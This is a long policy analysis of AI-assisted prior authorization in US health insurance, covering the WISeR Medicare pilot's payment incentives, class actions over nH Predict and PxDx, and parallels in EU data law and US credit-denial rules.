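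Suppose a doctor in Texas wants to give a patient a steroid injection in the spine. He sends the request to Cohere Health, WISeR's contractor for Texas, or to the regional company that processes Medicare's claims, which forwards it. Software may approve the request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case before the contractor can deny it. The contractor has three days to answer. If it refuses, the doctor can resubmit as often as he likes and ask to discuss the case with another clinician.

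The doctor can also skip the request, but the contractor then reviews his bill before Medicare pays it, which can take weeks or months. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a doctor can appeal only after he has performed the service and submitted a claim. If he won't risk working unpaid, his patient has no decision to appeal.

### How a contractor earns money from a denial

CMS pays WISeR contractors for each denial that stands and nothing for an approval. According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, CMS starts with Medicare's average regional spending on a visit for the denied service, applies a discount for denials that Medicare's regular contractors would have made anyway, and multiplies the result by a payment rate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Courthouse News that WISeR contractors can receive up to 20 percent of the savings.

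KFF puts the average price of a nerve-stimulator service at $17,200. With a discount of 3 percent, the figure CMS used as an illustration, and a rate of 20 percent, one denial that stands is worth

$17,200 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $3,337

Suppose the contractor denies 100 stimulator requests that meet Medicare's criteria. Seventy of the doctors resubmit and get approval, so CMS pays the contractor nothing for those requests. The other 30 patients give up, and the contractor collects about $100,000. If a physician spends ten minutes on each review at $200 an hour, all 170 reviews, including the resubmissions, cost less than $6,000. The contractor would have earned nothing by approving the 100 requests. It profits only from the patients who never get the care, who are also the ones its mistakes hurt most.

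### Whether the safeguards offset the incentive

Some of the rules remove a reason to deny requests. CMS pays only once in 120 days for the same patient, service and provider, so a contractor earns no more by refusing a request three times than by refusing it once. CMS holds the payment for up to a year if the doctor resubmits, and takes the money back after a successful appeal. According to a question-and-answer sheet that Warren County, NJ, posted, contractors also bear the cost of resubmissions, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time. That cost matters somewhat for cheap services but little for a stimulator. On a $500 service, a denial would earn the contractor $97, and the cost of three reviews would use that up.

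All of these rules depend on a doctor continuing to challenge a denial. CMS's audits can also check denials that nobody challenged. Contractors with poor scores for accuracy and speed lose part of their pay, but EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that the cut is only 5 to 10 percent.

Whether that deters a contractor depends on how many wrongful denials it issues. A contractor with 1,000 correct stimulator denials, worth $3.3 million, would earn less by adding 30 wrongful ones if the audit triggered the full 10 percent cut. If it added 112 that nobody successfully challenged, it would be paid for 90 percent of 1,112 denials, or about 1,001, and would earn slightly more than an accurate contractor. Each additional unchallenged wrongful denial would increase its profit. With a 5 percent cut, the break-even point falls to 53. The penalty therefore works best against small lapses, and for large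 ones CMS has to rely on its power to withhold payment or remove the contractor.

Doctors with good records can get a one-year exemption from review, known as a gold card. They need at least ten requests in the assessment period. Accounts of the required approval rate conflict. *July WISeR Updates* (2026), from the Washington contractor Virtix Health, gives 80 percent, while *CMS WISeR Model Introduces Gold Carding Exemptions in Texas* (2026), from the podiatrists' association APMA, gives 90 percent for Texas. In Washington only the last submission of each request counts, according to Virtix Health's *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program*, so a doctor who corrects the paperwork and is approved on resubmission isn't penalized. The exemption spares reliable doctors a good deal of work, but the contractor loses any income from the denials they would still have received, and its own decisions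 determine who qualifies.

### What happened in the first months

Much of what the public knows about the number of requests and denials comes from records that EFF obtained by suing. Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (National Law Review, 2026) reports an initial approval rate of 62 percent in Texas. Medicare Advantage plans denied only 7.7 percent of requests in 2024, but CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected misuse, so a higher denial rate was likely even with perfect reviewers. The totals don't show how many denials were wrong.

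The evidence of delay is stronger. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that, in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. The state's hospital association ran the survey, and hospitals earn money from the procedures, but CMS's letters to contractors confirm that backlogs existed.

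*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), a KFF Health News article, describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for spinal injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he needed approval. He got the injection about a month later, after driving ten hours in total.

CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March. The table follows Hanson's account of those letters and the replies.

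| State | Contractor | Problem CMS raised | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters had gone out by late February | Technical faults after a late start; reviews unaffected |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; most causes resolved |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal not working after an extended deadline | None in the released records |
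| Washington | Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters; questionable denial patterns | None in the released records |
| Oklahoma | Humata | No letter in the release | — |
| Texas | Cohere | No letter in the release | — |

### Which failures involved the AI

Most of these problems would have occurred with any software. An unsent letter delays a patient whether a model or a nurse made the decision. Some faults arose where data passed between organizations. In the first week, Innovaccer warned Ohio doctors that adding the wrong procedure codes could get a request dismissed (CGS Medicare, *WISeR Tips & Tricks*, 2026). One Ohio provider complained of waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number. Medicare's regional claims companies generate those numbers, so the contractor may not have been solely to blame.

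CMS caused part of the trouble by launching the program six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned that its software would be missing some functions and not fully tested, and that the company would approve every request automatically until it caught up. It blamed changing requirements and CMS's refusal to postpone. Yet Ohio providers were still reporting long waits in March, so planning to approve everything had not been enough to get patients prompt answers. Automatic approvals earned Innovaccer nothing, so its plan also shows that the payment formula doesn't explain everything a contractor does.

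Staffing is harder to assess. CMS required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The delays could have come from software faults or from a shortage of clinicians, since Virtix denied more than half of the requests it decided and needed a clinician for each denial.

The questionable denial patterns at Virtix are the most likely sign of bad medical judgment, by the software or by people. A model may have recommended too many denials, or reviewers may have misread Medicare's criteria. Without a record of what the software recommended in each case, nobody outside the company can tell which happened, and nobody can conclude that the AI has worked well.

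Since the launch, CMS has demanded corrective plans from Innovaccer and Virtix, introduced the exemptions, and clarified its rules on deadlines and partial approvals. When a doctor resubmits a request, Virtix now fills in the details from the earlier one.

### The agency's defense and the doctors' complaints

CMS has good reasons to want some control over these services. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal investigators found unusual billing and several cases of fraud. Under traditional Medicare, doctors earn more when they provide more services, so they have a financial interest in the decision, as the reviewers do.

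CMS also reports that after an earlier program required prior authorization for a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third between late 2019 and late 2023, to $35 million. An evaluation of a similar program for repeated ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. These results support prior authorization, but they are weak evidence for WISeR's payment method, which CMS itself describes as a "novel payment approach."

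The contractors stress that people make the denials. A Cohere spokesperson told Medscape that the company's technology is "never used to deny care" (article reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026). Virtix says a board-certified physician reviews every denial. Both statements may be true, but neither indicates how often those physicians reject a recommendation.

Doctors complain mainly about waiting and paperwork. One Ohio provider described patients "calling our offices crying in pain" because approvals had not come. Feedback forms attract people with grievances, so they don't measure how common such cases were, but they do show that delaying a service CMS classed as safe to postpone can still leave someone in severe pain. CMS's planning papers list cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, and delays there could do more harm.

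### The fight over records, and Congress

EFF asked CMS in January for its contracts, any tests of the software for accuracy or bias, and any audits. CMS acknowledged the request in February but released nothing, according to Healthcare Dive. EFF sued in March in federal court in San Francisco, where the case continues. CMS has since handed over about 1,000 pages that EFF published in September and more than 800 that followed in October, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

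The records released through the suit contain little information about the AI, though they reveal a lot about the program. EFF's list of them includes the contractors' agreements, status reports, applications from 66 companies and the guide to CMS's audits, but no audit results or tests of the contractors' tools. A state with the right to audit could demand those results and tests directly, but state insurance regulators have no such power over traditional Medicare.

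In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it. That conclusion allowed opponents to seek a repeal vote. On July 16 the Senate declined along party lines, 46 to 50, to take up Senator Ron Wyden's repeal resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

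Members of both parties in the House have opposed WISeR. The Republican-led Appropriations Committee voted in June to bar federal spending on the program, as it had in September 2025, but neither ban became law. The current stopgap funding law, which leaves the program running, expires on December 11, a few weeks before the new Congress takes office.

### What the trial can show about clinician review

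CMS chose the six states partly because evaluators can compare them with other states with the same regional claims company. An independent evaluation should therefore be able to estimate whether WISeR reduced the listed services, and whether more patients then went to emergency rooms or died. The comparison is essential for skin substitutes because CMS cut their price nationwide on the day WISeR began and expects spending on them to fall by nearly 90 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effect of the price cut to WISeR.

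The evaluation will have much more trouble isolating how reviewers' decisions are affected when their employer profits from denials. All six contractors work under the same payment formula and clinician requirement, so there is no comparison group of clinicians who review similar requests without that financial pressure. Each state also has only one contractor, so if Washington's denial rate stays above Texas's, the cause could be the software, the clinicians, or the requests that doctors send.

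CMS said it would collect data on approvals, denials, decision times and resubmissions, and on cases in which a contractor itself decides that its first denial was a mistake. CMS's list of planned measures doesn't include how often a clinician rejects the software's recommendation. Its conflict-of-interest requirements cover the contractors' governing bodies, but its request for applications sets no rule on whether an individual reviewer's pay may depend on denials.

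CMS could fill both gaps without ending the program. It could randomly assign 1,000 Texas requests to Cohere's clinicians and another 1,000 to clinicians who receive a fixed fee, with both groups using the same software. If Cohere's clinicians denied 38 percent and the fixed-fee clinicians denied 30 percent, the margin of error on the eight-point difference would be about four points, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Independent clinicians could then review samples from both groups, without knowing which group handled each request, to find out whether the extra denials were wrongful or the fixed-fee reviewers were too lenient. The second three-year agreements begin in 2029, so CMS has time to run the comparison before it decides whether to keep paying contractors this way.

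## Enforcing the rule: lawsuits, agencies and pledges

CMS can cut a WISeR contractor's pay because it hired the contractor, but a patient whose insurer breaks a rule usually has to persuade a court or an agency to act. In 2023, patients filed four proposed class actions over nH Predict and PxDx, seeking to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. None has reached trial. The patients rely on the insurers' written promises and on older statutes because the state AI laws came later.

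### The promise that survived in the UnitedHealth case

The estate of Gene Lokken and other Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Patients must normally finish the Medicare appeals process before suing over benefits, and none of these plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them because they had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

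Preemption hurt their case more. Under the test Tunheim applied, federal law displaces a state-law claim against a Medicare Advantage plan if the claim regulates the same subject as Medicare's standards or frustrates their purpose. Those standards already govern how a plan decides whether care is necessary. If a jury could hold UnitedHealth liable under state law for deciding unfairly, the state would in effect be setting a second standard.

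The US District Court for the District of Minnesota therefore dismissed most of the claims in February 2025, including those for unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and unfair competition (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The patients had argued that the first two required a court only to read the insurance agreement, but the court disagreed, according to the law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

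Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. In its "evidence of coverage," the document describing members' benefits, UnitedHealth said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court can determine whether the company kept that promise by comparing the document with what the company did, without deciding what Medicare requires. When UnitedHealth asked about the claims' scope, Tunheim limited them to breaches of the document's terms.

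The patients could therefore win without proving that any denial was medically wrong. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports UnitedHealth's position that its medical directors make the decisions. If a physician signed every denial after a coordinator had relied on the forecast, a jury would have to decide whether the physician made the decision or just approved the software's. Texas's ban on software that "partly" makes a denial raises almost the same question.

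The claim also depends on wording that the insurer may be able to change. If next year's document said that staff decide "with the help of software," future members would have a weaker case. A state could prevent this by requiring every policy it regulates to promise that a clinician will decide. A similar federal requirement for Medicare Advantage might backfire. Tunheim allowed the contract claims because they were independent of the Medicare Act, and a claim based on a promise that federal rules forced the insurer to make might not be.

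### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

UnitedHealth wanted to start with evidence about the named patients only and then ask the judge to end the case, but the court refused. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to produce records going back to 2017, two years before it says it began using nH Predict, so that the patients can see what changed.

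| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Reviews of stays | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities | Records on rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals |
| Staff | Pay, evaluations and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth employees |
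| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care, and related records of the naviHealth purchase | The value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute care | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let the company withhold the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to the contract claims. Her ruling follows from the narrow ground on which the case survived, since whether physicians made the decisions does not depend on how accurate the forecasts were. Even if the patients win everything they are asking for, the public might still not know how often nH Predict was wrong.

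The staff records may be more useful than the code would have been, because they could show whether naviHealth punished employees who departed from the forecast, as the patients allege. But the documents go to the patients' lawyers, and some may stay confidential. Georgetown Law's list of filings includes a July 2026 order on sealing.

The order left out rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals because a UnitedHealth witness declared that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for them. These facilities had the highest denial rates in the inspector general's 2026 audits. If the declaration is right, something other than nH Predict explains UnitedHealth's denials there.

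### Why the case will take at least four years

UnitedHealth could not meet the March 30 deadline for producing the records. It blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting files almost nine years old, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Elkins gave it another month and later extended the deadline again in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

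In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification, the step at which a judge decides whether one case can resolve everyone's claims. The last briefs on certification were due in the spring of 2027, and the case was to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Some of these dates have probably moved. On September 1, Elkins gave the patients an extra month for their expert reports and told both sides to propose new deadlines, and the court issued another scheduling order on September 18.

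At the September hearing, Elkins also let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Under this doctrine, customers generally can't sue over a price for being too high if a regulator approved it. The defense matters because one measure of damages, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is the extra premium that members paid for a review by clinicians that they did not get. The patients' lawyers cite an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer because the insurer had never disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. No judge has ruled on whether the defense succeeds here.

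Premium refunds would also match the harm poorly. Suppose a member pays $20 a month and a jury finds that the promised review was worth a tenth of that. She would recover $24 a year, whether or not UnitedHealth ever denied her care. With a million members, the company would owe $24 million a year, enough for it to take notice. But a patient who paid $16,000 for her own nursing-facility stay would also receive only $24 a year, and many Medicare Advantage members pay no separate premium at all. As an alternative, the patients have asked for compensation for the broken promise, which might give people with large bills much more.

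Some of them have already died. In July 2026, *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court to replace one plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate. Executors already represented Lokken and several others.

### The same tool at Humana

In *Barrows v. Humana*, a federal case in Kentucky, Medicare Advantage members make similar allegations about Humana's use of nH Predict. Sharon Merkley says she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal, and five more after a later hospital stay. The patients also say that Humana pays most claims that reach a federal administrative law judge, the third level of appeal, so that no case gets far enough for a court to review it.

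Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings had to assume that this was true when she ruled in August 2025. On that basis, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) excused the patients from finishing their appeals, as the Minnesota court had done. Jennings went further than Tunheim by holding that most of the claims never needed an appeal. The patients complained that they had paid for an individual assessment and received a cheaper one, which they could prove without reopening any denial. Patients seeking damages for the denials themselves would normally have to appeal first, so lawyers have a reason to ask for premium refunds even though the denials did the greater harm.

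The two courts also disagreed about preemption. Jennings allowed claims for fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025), while Tunheim had dismissed unjust enrichment. Humana argued that CMS already regulates how plans make coverage decisions and can punish insurers that mislead their members. This argument is serious, and a higher court may eventually have to settle it.

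Humana's written promise may be weaker than UnitedHealth's. According to Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the patients rely on a statement that the company would "work with" their doctors to help them get "the most appropriate care." An insurer that used a forecast could plausibly say it had kept that promise, but it would have a harder time saying it had kept a promise that physicians would decide.

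In its July *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the patients until October 15 to request class certification and Humana until January 13, 2027, to respond. The patients' reply is due on April 13. The court will not set a trial date until it has ruled on certification.

### The two cases against Cigna

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in federal court in Sacramento, concerns employer health plans, so ERISA governs it instead of the Medicare Act. A member of such a plan can sue for a benefit the plan owes her. She can also sue whoever runs the plan for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to follow the plan's terms and act in its members' interest.

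In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for benefits because the patients had not identified any plan terms that entitled them to the tests Cigna refused to cover. They had cited Cigna's coverage guidelines, which were not part of the plans. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains that the fiduciary claims survived for some patients because Cigna's policies said a "medical director" would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret the plans as permitting PxDx, but the court held that this interpretation was an abuse of discretion, at least on the facts the patients alleged.

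Here too, the patients' strongest claim rests on a written statement that a doctor would decide. A successful fiduciary claim would change how Cigna handles claims, whereas with a successful claim for benefits the patients would have had the test paid for.

Two patients also kept a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. They say Cigna broke the state's clinician requirement, which is older than SB 1120. SB 1120 added its AI rules to the same section of the code, so patients could try to enforce those rules in the same way. They could ask for a refund or a court order, but not damages.

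By August 2026, only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch were still listed as plaintiffs. Cigna notes in its answer that the judge dismissed the fiduciary and unfair-competition claims of three others, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

Class certification may decide whether the case is worth pursuing, because hardly anyone would sue alone over a $350 blood test. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients' lawyers say that Cigna applied one process to everybody, so a court can judge it in one trial. Cigna answers that each test has its own coverage policy, that many plans require members to appeal before suing, and that patients who used in-network doctors should not have owed anything. The last point is a good one if the patients want money, but it matters less if they want a court to stop the practice, which was the same no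 matter who had to pay.

In April 2026, a federal judge in New Jersey declined to reconsider her refusal to certify a class of patients who said United Healthcare had systematically denied them breast reconstruction (Ferrarin, 2026, *No Class Cert. Redo In United Healthcare Breast Surgery Fight*).

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) set an October 15, 2026, deadline for the certification motion. In August, both sides asked to move it to October 29, with the last brief due in March 2027. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) leaves the trial date of November 30, 2027, unchanged. According to the stipulation, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Insurers can fairly object that a lawsuit imposes this burden before any court has found wrongdoing.

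The parallel case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in Connecticut in November 2023 and makes similar claims about PxDx under ERISA and state unfair-competition law. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it relied on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The two groups of patients share document searches, and their lawyers question each Cigna witness once for both cases.

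### What no court has decided

So far, courts have ruled that patients may try to prove their claims. No court has found that UnitedHealth, Humana or Cigna let software make denials. No court in these cases has decided how much a physician must do before a denial counts as her decision. A ruling against Cigna on that question could affect insurers far beyond California, because most of the state laws also depend on a clinician's approval.

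It is also undecided whether any of the four groups can sue as a class, and whether a patient can recover a premium when her insurer broke its promise but would have denied the care anyway. A settlement before trial would leave all of these questions unresolved.

### When a government agency brings the case

ERISA lets the US Labor Department sue over employer plans, including the self-funded plans that state insurance law can't reach. In 2023, the department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for such plans. It alleged that UMR had used diagnosis codes to deny emergency-room claims, without considering whether a reasonable person with the patient's symptoms would have thought they were having an emergency. It also alleged that for about three years UMR had denied every claim for urine drug screening without checking whether the test was medically necessary. UMR settled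 for roughly $20 million to compensate patients.

In this case, as in the PxDx lawsuits, a code took the place of a look at the patient. But the department could rely on the existing duty to give each claim a full and fair review, without having to define AI or get a class certified. The weakness of this route is that a patient can complain to the department but can't make it sue, and a single agency oversees an enormous number of plans.

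As of early December 2026, no state appears to have announced a fine or an order under the new laws on automated review. Most of these laws are too recent for us to conclude much from that. Of the twelve compared earlier, four have not yet taken effect and another four took effect only between June and October. California's law has applied since January 2025, so the lack of announced enforcement there is more notable. Its insurers may be complying, or the state may not have checked.

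California's managed care regulator can fine a plan for each failure to meet the clinician requirement, but the money goes to a state fund instead of the patient. How the state counts failures matters as much as the amount of each fine. In the audit described earlier, two clinicians found 26 wrongful denials in a sample of 200 out of 20,000. If all the wrongful denials were for nursing-facility stays costing $16,000 and nobody appealed, the estimated 2,600 among all 20,000 would have saved the insurer $41.6 million. A fine of $16,000 for each one found in the sample would total only $416,000. Unless the regulator bases the fine on the estimated total, the insurer would keep most of what it saved.

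In Medicare Advantage, CMS can enforce the rules through its contracts with insurers. It can fine a company, bar it from enrolling new members or, in an extreme case, end the contract. An enrollment ban can cost a large insurer much more than a fine, and CMS can impose one without waiting for a trial. But ending a big contract would force many people to find new coverage, so insurers may reasonably doubt that CMS would do it. None of these sanctions by itself compensates a patient whose care the plan refused to cover.

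### The insurers' pledge and its first year

In June 2025, the Trump administration announced that dozens of insurers had signed a six-part pledge to improve prior authorization. Among other things, they promised to require it for fewer services, answer more requests immediately and continue to have clinicians review any request they decline to approve on medical grounds. The last promise changed little, since insurers say they already do this.

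A year later, some insurers said they would not carry out every part of the pledge, and some did not sign an updated version (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*). The trade group AHIP says health plans have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, an 11 percent reduction.

That figure is hard to interpret. If 6.5 million is 11 percent of the total, the total was about 59 million. Yet Medicare Advantage plans alone made nearly 53 million determinations in 2024, and the pledge also covers employer plans and Medicaid managed care. AHIP may have counted only some companies or services. And if insurers dropped the requirement for services they nearly always approved, they saved doctors time without preventing many denials.

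Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and physician who took part in the original announcement, told the reporters that the pledge has "no teeth." Sabrina Corlette, a health insurance researcher at Georgetown University, said that voluntary pledges rarely make things better for patients. Still, a pledge has one advantage over state law, because a national insurer can apply it to Medicare Advantage at once, and to self-funded plans if the employers agree, without any dispute about preemption.

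A written promise to members can have legal force, as the UnitedHealth case shows, but insurers made this pledge to the government and the public. A patient would have trouble suing over it unless her insurer had also put it in her plan documents. The administration could have asked the insurers to do that.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who can start it | How long it takes | Evidence it produces | What the patient receives |
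|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuit | Patients with a lawyer willing to take the case | Four years or more to reach trial in the nH Predict and PxDx cases | Internal documents and sworn testimony, often confidential | Possibly a refund, damages or a change in practice |
| Labor Department lawsuit | The department | Usually years | Claims data and internal documents | Repayment, if the settlement or judgment provides it |
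| State penalty | The state regulator, sometimes after a complaint | Unknown under the new laws | Logs, samples of denials and tests of the tool, where the law allows them | Usually nothing directly |
| Contract sanction | CMS | Potentially months | Audit results, which CMS may not release | Better treatment in future, but no payment |
| Voluntary pledge | The insurers | Immediate, if they carry it out | Whatever they choose to publish | Fewer requests to make; no remedy for a broken promise |

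None of these would get the woman with the broken hip into a nursing facility this week. She needs an appeal for that, which can reverse her denial in days but leaves the insurer free to treat the next patient the same way. Enforcement has to change how the insurer treats everyone else, and the threat of it works only if the expected penalty for breaking the rule exceeds the savings. If an insurer saves $16,000 on each wrongful denial and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $160,000 for each denial caught.

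Few legislatures would set fines that high. Logs and random audits could achieve a similar effect with smaller fines by raising the chance of being caught. At a one-in-two chance, the break-even penalty falls to $32,000.

A state could also let its regulator order an insurer to reopen every denial that a faulty process may have affected, not just those in the audit sample, and repay anyone who bought the care themselves. This would remove much of the insurer's gain, and patients would not need to know that software was involved. It would do less for people who went without treatment, because they have no bill to submit. The law would need to set a fixed payment for them, or the insurer would still profit most from patients who could not afford the care.

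## The same mechanisms in lending, employment and trading

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The European Union's current data law has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, and US securities brokers have had to put limits on their trading software since 2011. These rules share some mechanisms with the utilization review laws but apply in markets where companies' incentives and the speed of decisions are different.

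### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The wording is close to that of an American sole-basis ban, and a company could try to avoid it the same way, by having a person agree with the software.

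The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

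The court held that calculating the score was a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the woman no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

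A sole-basis ban leaves a similar gap. The dermatologist who spent a minute approving the software's draft denial for the 60-year-old man with a state-regulated policy probably did enough to satisfy a law like Nebraska's. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a regulator would ask what usually happens after the software recommends a denial. If the insurer's physicians agreed in 98 of every 100 such cases, the recommendation could count as the decision, even though a physician signed each denial.

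A regulator measuring how often a bank departs from its credit scores has to choose the right cases to count. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 100 have low scores, and refuses 97 of those. It also refuses 180 of the 900 applicants with good scores, for other reasons. The bank could truthfully say that it departs from the score in 18 percent of cases, even though it refuses 97 percent of applicants with low scores. The finding in the SCHUFA case concerned only low scores, so a bank could not have rebutted it with the overall figure.

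A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since careful reviewers also agree with an accurate tool. Article 22 reduces this problem by allowing automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes them or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data, which utilization review always involves. An American legislature that adopted the SCHUFA test should likewise attach it to a right to a fresh review rather than a flat ban, which could prohibit accurate tools whose reviewers do their jobs well.

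The ruling leaves some room for argument. It gives no percentage for "strongly," and an article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that the result depended on the factual finding about banks. The court also emphasized that the case involved three parties. An insurer that buys recommendations from a contractor fits that pattern better than one that builds its own tool and so can't say that another company holds the explanation.

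The judgment does not show how many lenders comply. It includes no count of refusals, and a regulator would need each lender's scores and decisions to calculate one.

### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to design them for human oversight. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Most American laws on clinician review don't require this of vendors. Such a requirement could help a reviewer whose software shows her only a summary, because she can't exercise independent judgment if the tool makes the original notes hard to reach.

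But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum for how many mistakes an overseer must catch. A vendor could provide all the listed controls to a reviewer who never uses them.

The duty has no compliance record because it does not apply yet. It was due to begin for these systems on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier moved the date to December 2, 2027, National Law Review reports.

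### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit or cuts a customer's existing limit must tell the person why in an adverse-action notice. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the standard, under which the reasons must be specific and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored."

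The federal rule on prior authorization also requires a specific reason, but unlike the lending rule, it does not require that reason to be a factor actually used in the decision. This leaves room for an insurer to cite a true fact that played no part in the denial, which would be illegal for a lender.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, explained in two circulars how this applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify any. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) adds that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the agency's sample form if it isn't the real reason. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* gives the agency's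 example of a lender that lowers a customer's credit limit because of her spending. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would have to name the behavior that counted against her. According to the same article, the agency's 2022 guidance did not analyze how lenders with complex models could comply.

Compliance can be difficult even with a small model. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10 percent, and its model produces these estimates:

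| Applicant's file | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| Low card balances, long time in job | 4% |
| High card balances, long time in job | 6% |
| Low card balances, short time in job | 5% |
| High card balances, short time in job | 15% |

Suppose a lender uses a risk model and refuses an applicant with high balances and a new job. One common way to explain the model's result is to average what each factor adds to her risk across the possible orders of adding them. High balances add 2 points to an otherwise good file and 10 to a file that already shows a new job, an average of 6. The new job adds 1 point to an otherwise good file and 9 to a file that already shows high balances, an average of 5. The averages sum to 11, the gap between her risk and that of the best file.

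If the notice lists both the applicant's card debt and her short time in her job, it is accurate but doesn't tell her that changing either one would get her the loan. If it lists only the debt, which is the larger factor, she may spend a year paying off her cards when she could have waited until she had been in her job longer. The duty to give reasons can therefore apply to complex models, but a drafter has to decide whether the notice should explain the refusal or tell the person what would change it. A doctor deciding whether to send another document needs to know what would change the decision.

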